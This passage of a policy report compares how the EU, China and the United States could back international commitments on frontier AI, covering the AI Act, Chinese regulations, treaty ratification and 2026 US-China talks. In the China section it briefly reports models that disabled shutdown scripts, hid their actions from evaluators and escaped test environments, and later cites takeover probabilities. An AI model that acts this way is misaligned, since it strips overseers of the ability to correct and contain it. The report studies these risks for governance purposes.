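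In Downs and colleagues' terms, this treaty is very shallow for the EU. Eunews reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen welcomed the signing by writing that the AI Act "goes global". The signing is good evidence that a prior law makes it easy to join a treaty that resembles it, but much weaker evidence about whether the EU could join a treaty that required more.

### Could the EU keep a promise about training runs?

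The AI Act gives the EU part of each power it would need to carry out the earlier sample commitment on notice and evaluation for training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

| Power | What the AI Act provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Know about training runs | Notice within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP | Models that the developer never intends to sell in the EU |
| Obtain information and inspect | Documents, access to the model and interviews with staff | An express right in the model rules to enter data centres |
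| Stop or limit a run | Orders to reduce risks, or to keep a model off the market | A clear power to halt training before release |
| Punish breaches | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Penalties large enough for the most valuable breaches |
| Share evidence abroad | Exchange with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements | Such agreements with the countries that would join |

The EU is well ahead of the United States on most of these. Since 10 August, the Commission has had detailed rules for how developers must give its evaluators access to a model and how it appoints outside experts. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces these rules. The power to share confidential evidence with foreign regulators matters especially for a treaty, and the American bills of 2026 don't seem to include it.

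The fines are also bigger. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. If it had a 20% chance of getting caught, that fine would deter a breach worth less than €120 million, while the fine under California's law would deter one worth less than $200,000. A breach at the frontier could still be worth more than €120 million, so the threat to remove a model from the market may matter more than the fine.

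The Act's gaps would be harder to defend to a treaty partner. Its duties apply mainly to models that developers place on the EU market. The Commission would have little authority over a model that a company trained in Texas and used only inside its American offices. Even if the company trained the model in France and used it only inside its offices there, the Act's exclusion for research might protect it. To make a firm commitment about training, the EU would probably have to amend the Act to cover unreleased models.

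The EU would also need better ways to check what companies tell it. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament warned EU leaders in November that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The group asked for the capacity to verify claims about things like compute use. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, 38 of them in its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the 2027 budget.

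The ERTA doctrine would not necessarily give the EU sole power over an agreement to cap training, either. The EU has exclusive power over the Council of Europe convention because the convention overlaps heavily with existing EU rules. A cap on training would overlap much less with the AI Act, and the decision by the Council of the EU requires lawyers to assess each future AI agreement separately. The Act also excludes AI that governments use exclusively for military or national security purposes, so an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions would be a matter for France, as a nuclear power.

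The EU's bigger problem, which even perfect legal powers would not solve, is that most frontier training happens elsewhere. McNeil describes the bloc as a distant third in AI behind the United States and China. France has Mistral, but an EU promise to control training on its own territory would cover few of the training runs that worry anyone, so China would gain little by matching it.

### Pressure from Washington

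The companies that the EU most needs to regulate are American, so enforcement can become a dispute with the US government. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". In August 2025 he had threatened tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. The export threat is serious because European developers depend on those chips.

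The EU hasn't given up enforcement in response. The Commission continued to question OpenAI and Anthropic through the autumn, and the Google fine shows that it is willing to annoy Washington. But other governments have reason to watch what it does if it opens formal investigations. An agreement that relied on the AI Act would be worth less if the Commission avoided its strongest penalties whenever the White House objected, which would be voluntary defection in Putnam's terms.

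An agreement that included the United States would ease this conflict, since the US government could hardly object to Europe enforcing a rule that the United States had also accepted. That gives the EU a reason to want a treaty even though it already has its own law. The bribery law gave American companies a similar reason to want a treaty in the 1980s, though in the EU's case it is the regulator who wants others to adopt the same rules.

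### Can EU rules spread without a treaty?

Perhaps the EU doesn't need other governments to agree to anything. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad through the EU's market. A foreign company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and if making one product is cheaper than making two, it will follow them everywhere. Foreign legislatures may later copy the rules, sometimes because companies that already comply want their domestic rivals to do the same.

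The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies based outside the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Frontier models also fit Bradford's argument in one respect, because training a separate model for European users is very expensive, although showing them different labels is easy. If a company tests a model for dangerous capabilities and protects its weights in order to sell in Europe, users in other countries benefit too.

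There is some evidence that this works. In 2018 Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's data protection law to its customers worldwide. In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung, two AI governance researchers, predicted that parts of the planned AI Act would probably spread in both ways Bradford describes. The biggest American developers have since signed the Code of Practice, and the American state laws require safety frameworks much like those in the Code.

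It is hard to know how much of this similarity the EU caused. Some leading developers were publishing safety frameworks in 2023, before the Act passed, and both the Code and the state laws may have copied those frameworks.

Companies have also treated Europe separately. In 2024 Meta withheld its new models that could process images from the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty, and offered no separate version there. Other developers have released products in Europe months later than elsewhere. Legislatures outside the EU don't always follow its rules either. Canada's government proposed an AI law in 2022 that resembled the EU's in part, but the bill died in January 2025.

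The EU can use market access to make a company comply only if complying would cost the company less than leaving. If access to European customers is worth €5 billion a year to a developer, it would pay €500 million for tests to keep that access. But it would do better to leave Europe than to cancel a training run worth €20 billion. The Brussels effect can therefore spread evaluations, security measures and incident reports much more easily than limits on development. It doesn't affect a company that sells only in China, or a government that trains models for its own armed forces.

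A company can stop following EU rules abroad whenever it chooses, but a state that ratifies a treaty owes compliance to the other parties until it lawfully withdraws. The Commission doesn't appear to regard the EU's market as a substitute for an agreement. Uuk summarises a *Financial Times* report that the EU has renewed its push for a global AI pact since the American midterms, working through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Von der Leyen said that working with the new Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, but that it would take time.

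## Do China's AI rules prepare it for binding commitments?

China began regulating AI before the EU or any American state had a law on frontier models, with rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, objects that Western plans for AI governance treat China as the difficult last participant, although it has extensive rules, assessments, filing requirements and technical standards. If regulating at home makes a country readier for a treaty, China should be readier than the United States. But most of China's rules cover what AI systems tell the public, while a treaty on frontier AI would cover how companies train and test them.

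### What Chinese developers already have to do

| Rules | In force since | Main duties | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | File influential algorithms with regulators and let users turn recommendations off | Content and consumer protection |
| Synthetic media ("deep synthesis") | January 2023 | Label realistic fakes, and file and assess influential services | Content and fraud |
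| Generative AI | August 2023 | Assess the security of influential public services and file them | Content |
| Labelling | September 2025 | Put visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated material | Content |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | No new duties specific to frontier developers, but higher fines for security failures | Network security |

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads most of China's AI regulation. Since 2023, developers have in practice had to file every public-facing model before launch. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 records that companies had filed by November 2025.

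A 2024 technical standard shows what regulators mean by security. It requires companies to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. The first group of risks concerns violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the government. The effect is visible in tests cited by the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, in which leading Chinese models refused, evaded or gave the official line on questions about Tiananmen, Taiwan and President Xi Jinping.

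A model could do well on these questions even if nobody had checked whether it could copy itself to another server. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) therefore cautions against assuming that Chinese and Western officials mean the same thing by "AI safety". If they don't, two governments could sign an agreement to test models for safety and then test for quite different things.

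Still, Chinese companies have learned to satisfy a regulator before they launch a product. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told The New York Times in *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* that Alibaba and OpenAI face quite different legal requirements for testing before deployment. In most of the United States, companies can release a chatbot without asking a regulator first.

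### From content to loss of control

Chinese officials worry about AI escaping human control, but they have mostly addressed the risk in guidance without legal force. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. It said nobody could rule out a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. Version 2.0, published a year later, said a sudden "leap" in intelligence could come before such behaviour, and added preventing loss of control as a principle. An expert commentary on the Cyberspace Administration of China's website linked that principle to human survival, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

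The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee drafted the text with research institutes and companies, under the CAC's guidance. This version treats some of the danger as already present. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid what they had done from evaluators, and broke out of test environments into real systems. It also says that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and calls for work on shared international guidelines for catastrophic risks. But it makes promoting innovation the "first priority" and recommends giving companies room to make and correct mistakes.

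The Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies issued more specific guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. According to the Straits Times, the agencies asked developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and listed "operational loss of control" among the risks. Chinese standards let developers hire outside assessors but don't provide for independent monitors inside companies.

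China's industry ministry counted nearly 200 key AI standards by August, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that TC260 has proposed eight more on agents, six of them for the next year or two. China has a mandatory standard for labelling AI content, but it doesn't appear to have one that requires frontier developers to test whether their models could escape human control or help with weapons.

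Chinese experts disagree about how urgent the risk of losing control of AI is. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, reported in May that frontier models' safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. An earlier issue covered a report by a major state-affiliated think tank, which accepted that general AI could escape control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely soon. That judgement became harder to defend in August, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

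### Legislation, warnings and export controls in 2026

China has no comprehensive AI law. According to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), the State Council, China's cabinet, announced in 2023 that it would work towards one, but by 2025 its annual plan mentioned only general work on AI legislation. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the national planning agency, promised to speed up a "basic, comprehensive" law and promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Justice Minister He Rong had made a similar promise about legislation that spring.

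Neither official gave a date. Legal scholars have written their own drafts, including one from Zhejiang University in October, but the government doesn't appear to have published one. National bills normally go through up to three readings, so a law before late 2027 would be fairly quick. Standards for the "whole life cycle" could include training, which the present rules barely cover, but it is unclear from Wang's statement whether they would be mandatory.

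The strongest warning came two weeks later, in an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. It said that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, and that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

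That caution seems right. Xi had already said in July that AI should always remain under human control, so the essay fits the official line. But CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that most Chinese policymakers see AI as powerful and governable. Someone who believes better management will keep AI safe can sincerely fear losing control of it and still refuse a limit on training.

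China's most concrete step of the autumn concerned exports. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that met any one of three tests, which Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out in the magazine South Reviews:

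- its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
- it ranks among the world's ten most capable.

The first figure matches the threshold in the California and New York laws. If Washington and Beijing had to agree on which models a treaty covers, they could start from a number that officials in both countries have used. But the Chinese draft uses it to decide which technology may go abroad, and a company could train a model of any size without telling anyone.

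The draft also exempts technology that developers have already made public. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, but Rong expects the open versions to face no real restriction. The exemption matters for a treaty because many leading Chinese developers publish their model weights, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may later regulate open models according to their risk.

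### How far the rules would carry a commitment

Keeping the sample promise of notice and an agreed evaluation for every training run above 10^26 FLOP would require all five powers. China's published rules provide only parts of them.

| Power | What Chinese rules provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Know about training runs | A registry of models that companies offer to the public | Notice before training, and records of models that stay inside a company |
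| Obtain information and inspect | Regulators can question providers of public services about their training data and algorithms | An express right to check a run in progress |
| Stop or limit a run | Orders to suspend a public service | A clear power to halt training for safety reasons |
| Punish breaches | Fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) under the Cybersecurity Law | A penalty for unapproved training |
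| Share evidence abroad | Officials can approve some transfers of data | A procedure for foreign verifiers |

China's generative AI rules expressly exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap for research, but it requires notice when a developer expects a model to cross the Act's threshold. On paper, China is behind the EU in regulating training and, apart from its registry, not far ahead of California.

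The government can do more than its written powers suggest. A maximum fine of 10 million yuan with a 20% chance of getting caught would deter only a breach worth less than about $280,000. But in 2022 the CAC used several data and security laws together to fine the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's public offering two days before trading was due to begin.

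The government can even act against companies that have left the country. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026 China's planning agency ordered the parties to undo the deal, Rong reports, and by August Manus was independent again.

Sharing evidence is the hardest of the five. A 2021 law forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval, and state secrets law covers much more. The October export controls could also be a barrier, because giving foreign inspectors an unreleased model might count as a restricted transfer. A treaty would need to come with clear permission to share evidence, as it would in the United States.

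### Who has to agree in Beijing

Under China's Constitution, the State Council concludes treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones. The committee acts for the full legislature between its yearly sessions. A 1990 law requires its approval for several kinds of agreements, including political treaties and any that conflict with existing Chinese law. The State Council can approve many others alone. The Standing Committee would probably have to ratify a binding agreement with the United States on frontier AI.

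Ratifying a treaty is much easier in China than in the United States, where it takes 67 votes in the Senate. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies by simple majority and seldom rejects what the Party leadership wants. The committee also passes most national laws, so it could ratify a treaty and amend the relevant law at the same session. The State Council could create the less drastic powers needed to implement the treaty by issuing binding regulations itself, though only a law could create new crimes.

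Yet China has left important treaties unratified for decades. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1998, and has ratified neither. The United States hasn't ratified the test ban either, which gives Beijing a reason to wait, and the rights treaty would require changes that the Party doesn't want. So China's win-set has limits too, but the Party settles them in private before anyone votes, and neither treaty failed in a vote.

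Xi has the most effective veto over an AI treaty, because he heads the Party, the commission that commands the armed forces, and the Party bodies that oversee foreign affairs and cyberspace. Few officials would openly resist a treaty he wanted.

Parts of the Chinese state could still weaken a binding commitment. The commerce ministry and planning agency care about growth and exports, and the Ministry of State Security would probably object to foreign inspectors in data centres. The military could insist on keeping its own computing out of any agreement, as the American military surely would.

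Companies have no formal veto, but they take part early. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu were involved in closed-door talks on export restrictions that began in June. The options then included keeping the most capable future models inside China. The October draft was milder, though outsiders can't tell how much the companies influenced the change. In 2023, regulators also heavily revised their draft rules on generative AI, and the final version dropped or softened several duties that companies had found impractical.

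A limit on AI systems that develop their successors would probably meet more resistance. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, who thinks Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

Chinese leaders may be more willing to regulate the country's AI industry when they are confident in it. Scholars at the Carnegie Endowment write that Beijing favoured economic stimulus and regulatory flexibility after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, when Chinese developers seemed far behind. After the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025, leaders became more confident and promised to create and improve AI laws. If that pattern holds, American export controls could make a treaty harder to reach by making Chinese leaders feel behind again, although the prospect of easing those controls could also give Beijing a reason to negotiate.

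Some advisers who take catastrophic risk seriously have good access to China's leaders. According to another Carnegie Endowment paper, China's AI safety association gives prominent roles to the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. They can present ideas to leaders, but they can't make a ministry accept them.

### Chemical weapons: regulations in 1995, ratification in 1997

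China has already joined a treaty that sends foreign inspectors into commercial plants, the Chemical Weapons Convention. It signed the convention in January 1993. In December 1995 the State Council issued regulations that sorted chemicals into classes based on the convention, required permits to make the most dangerous ones, and made companies report on their production. The Standing Committee approved ratification a year later, and China deposited its ratification on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States.

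China had done much more to prepare by that day than the United States had. Chinese officials already had the power to collect declarations from factories, which American officials still lacked. International inspectors have since carried out hundreds of inspections in China.

China regulated domestically before it ratified, but it wasn't domestic-first in the full sense, because the regulations came almost three years after it signed and copied categories that negotiators had already settled. Britain followed much the same sequence. Beijing could repeat this sequence for frontier AI without waiting for a comprehensive law, since a State Council regulation was enough last time.

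The chemical case was easier in two ways. In 1995 much of China's chemical industry belonged to the state and answered to its own ministry, while most leading AI developers are private companies that compete fiercely. China also stood to gain from the convention, which obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. An AI treaty would need to offer China a comparable benefit.

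Good preparation also didn't settle every doubt about China's compliance. In several recent reports, the US State Department has said it can't certify that China is meeting its obligations under the convention, citing research on drugs and toxins that could have military uses.

### Could China deliver, and could anyone tell?

Optimists about Chinese implementation point out that companies are already used to filing models, answering regulators and changing products on request. According to AI Safety in China, when a popular open-source agent called OpenClaw raised security worries in March 2026, the national cybersecurity emergency team and the Ministry of State Security published warnings within about a week of each other. A Party leadership that can stop Ant's share sale or reverse the sale of Manus could presumably, without new legislation, order a handful of developers to give notice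 of training runs.

Sceptics reply that the government uses this authority in bursts. In 2025 the CAC acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse. In April 2026 it penalised three apps for failing to label AI content, according to *China AI · 2026-05-02* (2026). Such campaigns can remove a lot of bad content, but they are poorly suited to overseeing training runs. As a hypothetical example, suppose inspectors are active only during one three-month campaign a year. A three-month training run starting on a random date would overlap with the campaign half the time, and a developer that knew the dates could avoid it altogether.

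Central control is also looser than it looks from abroad. Qian reads the registry as evidence of "a free-for-all, not a central plan". Local governments do much of the daily enforcement, and they want successful AI companies and data centres in their own cities. Local enforcement can fail, as it did in 2016 when environmental officials in the city of Xi'an blocked the inlets of air pollution monitors with cotton to get cleaner readings. Beijing improved matters by sending teams to inspect local governments, which suggests that leaders can fix this problem when they care enough.

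A harder problem is that Chinese regulators answer to the same leadership that wants a strong AI industry. If the Party decided to break an agreement, which Putnam would call voluntary defection, the CAC couldn't refuse to go along, and neither a court nor a newspaper could easily expose it. McGuire goes further in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, arguing that Beijing won't negotiate on AI safety in good faith. That is a prediction about motives, and the statements of 2026 are at least some evidence against it, though a government can make such statements without meaning them.

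The two camps are partly answering different questions. Party authority makes involuntary defection less likely in China than in the United States, because no legislature will block the leader's promise. It also makes voluntary defection easier to carry out and hide. The United States therefore mainly has to show that it can keep a promise, while China mainly has to show that it will. For this reason, a comprehensive AI law in China would reassure Washington less than an American law would reassure Beijing.

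Foreign access would do more to answer that doubt. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some of the civilian nuclear sites that China has offered for inspection, and its inspections don't depend on Chinese nuclear regulators being independent of the Party. An AI agreement could work the same way, with joint tests, sensors in data centres and interviews with staff. The most useful Chinese rule for this would be a short State Council regulation that lets foreign verifiers in and protects the people who talk to them.

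## Which order do people in the AI debate defend, and why?

Most proposals for governing frontier AI imply an order, but few argue for it directly. Which order people favor usually depends on what they expect to happen if one country restrains its developers and others don't. Those who expect that country to gain experience and credibility tend to favor domestic regulation first, while those who expect it to lose its lead want an international agreement first, or no limits at all.

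### Regulating first to make a promise credible

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies or models. National regulators would apply agreed minimum standards to developers on their territory, and the organisation would check whether each country's system was good enough. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Similar bodies already exist for aviation, shipping and money laundering.

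National regulators can react quickly when a company breaks a standard, and leaving enforcement to them gives a developer less reason to fear that foreign inspectors will learn its secrets. To discourage countries from relying on others to do the enforcing, the scheme would require each country, after a transition period, to write the trade restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. The restrictions would then apply to a violator unless governments acted together to waive them, whereas punishing a violator usually requires joint action.

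A country would need a domestic system before it could get a certificate, but it wouldn't know exactly what that system had to include until governments had agreed on the standards. Trager and colleagues want countries to start building regulators now, and governments to settle the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. Much of the domestic regulation would therefore come after the first international agreement but before certification.

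Belfield's proposal is closer to a true domestic-first position. It would make chip imports depend on a certified national system. Companies would first notify their government of large training runs, and later they would have to submit a case that a run was safe. An international agency would then align the national systems.

Belfield wrote in 2024 that governments had already taken the first steps. For the United States, that claim relied on President Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked. A domestic-first plan needs lasting domestic rules, and an executive order is easy to undo. Belfield also thought building all the institutions might take years or decades.

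The best argument for regulating first is that it would make American commitments more credible. China has good reason to doubt that Congress would impose a limit on American companies just because a president had promised one, and would have much less reason if the companies were already obeying it. That favours passing a law before a commitment takes effect, but not necessarily before talks begin, since the two countries could negotiate an agreement that binds neither until both have the necessary laws. A prior law also wouldn't stop a later president from withdrawing.

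### Agreeing first because restraint alone may backfire

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt dangerous AI development. The coalition would restrict the scale of training and some kinds of research, but people would keep access to today's safe applications. They assume that the two countries don't trust each other, so verification is central to their proposal.

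If an AI system could escape human control and threaten everyone, it would matter little which country built it. A ban in one country would leave the danger from systems built elsewhere. Scholefield and colleagues add that the supply chain for AI hardware crosses many borders, so checking compliance will probably require several governments.

One country's restraint could even make things worse. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a race between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's discoveries. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to pick up, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader can therefore pause briefly without losing its lead.

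But in the same model, some domestic rules lower the leader's own risk of catastrophe while raising the world's. A monthly limit on risk, for example, slows the leader mainly towards the end, when its systems are most capable, which gives the follower time to catch up and build equally dangerous systems. Rules that reserve part of a company's computing power for customers spread the delay more evenly.

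These results depend on assumed values, not measured ones. In Gan's model, for example, the follower gets about 81% of its initial progress from the leader, a figure calculated to fit other assumptions. The model shows that a domestic limit *can* backfire, which refutes the claim that stricter national rules always make the world safer. It doesn't show that a particular bill would backfire, and it has little bearing on rules that hardly slow developers, such as a duty to report incidents.

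The main weakness of negotiating a treaty first is that the talks could fail after several years, leaving the United States with neither an agreement nor a regulator. A country that had started with domestic regulation would at least have a regulator.

### Proposals that don't fit one order

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty under which AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. This is close to a parallel order, in which domestic regulation and international commitments advance together. Several countries, including the United States and Britain, already have such institutes, and some of the proposed measures could start immediately. The treaty is meant to give the institutes authority over developers, but in the United States, Congress would probably also have to grant it.

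*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, puts a treaty first. The group says international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation in the story. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause AI development in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and resume it in 2040.

Soon after publishing the scenario, however, the AI Futures Project wrote that in reality it might be good to start at home and expand from there. It argued that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and could steal American research. China might also choose to follow. If it didn't, the experience would still help with a later agreement, and the United States could speed up again if it was about to lose its lead.

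As an example, the group imagines a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over if development proceeds at full speed. Strict domestic rules that still kept the United States ahead of China might cut that to about 40%. The group thinks domestic limits could gain a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. So it still wants the agreement as early as possible and has changed its mind only about where to begin.

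The "Pacing the Frontier" letter from employees of AI companies does not clearly support either order. Governments would need the pacing tools it calls for whether they first used them under a national law or a treaty, so supporters of either order could sign it.

Then in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He had written in an earlier essay that authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democracies slowed down. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already publicly opposed the idea.

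Parekh describes the companies as proposing to slow down and asking the government to make the slowdown binding on everyone. Amodei's follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for AI legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has taken towards them. So in practice Amodei is starting domestically, with voluntary action and then a law. But he also considers a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger, which limits how much he could want American companies to slow down if Chinese ones didn't.

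### The China-race argument

Others want neither domestic limits nor a treaty. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that American leadership in AI is a foundation of the country's security, and that rivals would use any new limits on American companies to catch up with or overtake them.

McBride and Thierer don't think a treaty would solve this. People disagree about what "safe" AI means even within one country, and governments break their promises when they feel threatened. Checking compliance would require deep access to models and code, which they think governments and companies are very unlikely to allow. Nuclear inspectors could at least look for rare or bulky components, while the cost of training a given AI model is falling quickly. McBride and Thierer think it wise for countries to talk about AI safety, but they object to binding limits.

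The comparison with nuclear weapons supports them less than it seems to. According to Belfield, many steps in the supply chain for advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Frontier training also needs huge data centres. Their point about cheating is stronger, since the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty, though that treaty had no inspectors.

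The value of a lead is also unclear. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities a country has to lead on, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models turns into military domination. The answers affect which rules a country can safely adopt. If a lead of a few months has little military value, a test that delays each model by two weeks does almost no harm to security.

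People usually make the race argument against regulation, but it can also support a treaty. The argument is that American limits do harm when China doesn't share them. It doesn't apply to limits that China also accepts, if the United States can check that China is complying. Someone who relies only on this argument should oppose a strict domestic law today but support the same limits in an agreement. The Senate took much the same position on climate in 1997. Someone who also rejects the agreement needs a second claim, that China would cheat and get away with it.

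Suppose a senator scores the present race at 0, a slowdown by both countries at +30, and an American slowdown that China ignores at −20. If *q* is the chance that China keeps an agreement, the agreement's expected score is 30*q* − 20(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is above 40%. If inspections would catch cheating early enough to cut the loss from 20 to 5, the senator should support the agreement when *q* is above about 14%. Better verification can therefore lead the senator to support an agreement without trusting China any more than before.

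This could cause a deadlock. China may refuse to sign until a US law makes the American commitment credible, while Congress refuses to pass a law until China signs. Congress could break the deadlock by passing limits that take effect only when China accepts equivalent ones. China would then know what Congress was willing to impose, and American companies would lose nothing in the meantime. The AI Futures Project suggests a more flexible version, in which the United States sets a limit on risk, then relaxes it if China speeds up or responds in kind if China regulates.

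### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The 2026 talks between the United States and China show how far two governments can get without an American law on frontier AI. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. China confirmed both steps in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

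Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

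| Step | What both governments have said | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | They will exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI | Whether it will produce shared tests or limits |
| Incident channel | They will set one up | What counts as an incident, who runs the channel and what happens after an alert |
| Humans in military decisions | AI should stay under human control, in general terms | Whether China accepts Bessent's version, and which decisions it covers |

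The incident channel has large gaps. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), nobody had said publicly by mid-November who would staff the channel.

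The military understanding is vaguer still. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but also that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major" military actions, which would cover much less. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, but doesn't mention a military agreement. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

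None of this appears to be legally binding. A government can hardly breach an agreement to exchange views. The promise to set up a channel is more definite, but neither side seems to have published a signed text making it a legal obligation, so if Washington never staffed the channel, it would be breaking a political commitment.

The United States could take these steps without a frontier AI law because they require nothing of private companies, so we can infer little from them about whether a president could promise to limit American developers. They do weaken the view that China won't engage at all. McBride and Thierer cited China's refusal to sign a non-binding document on military AI. China has since agreed to regular talks, but it has been silent on the military understanding, so their example still gives that view some support.

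The same months also showed that the lack of a domestic law may not be the main obstacle. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told other Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. Even if Congress passed a frontier AI law, Trump might not want to agree to the same limits with China. The September summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought its working groups could stop disputes from escalating, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Trump and Xi are due to meet again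 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### How long a sequence can take

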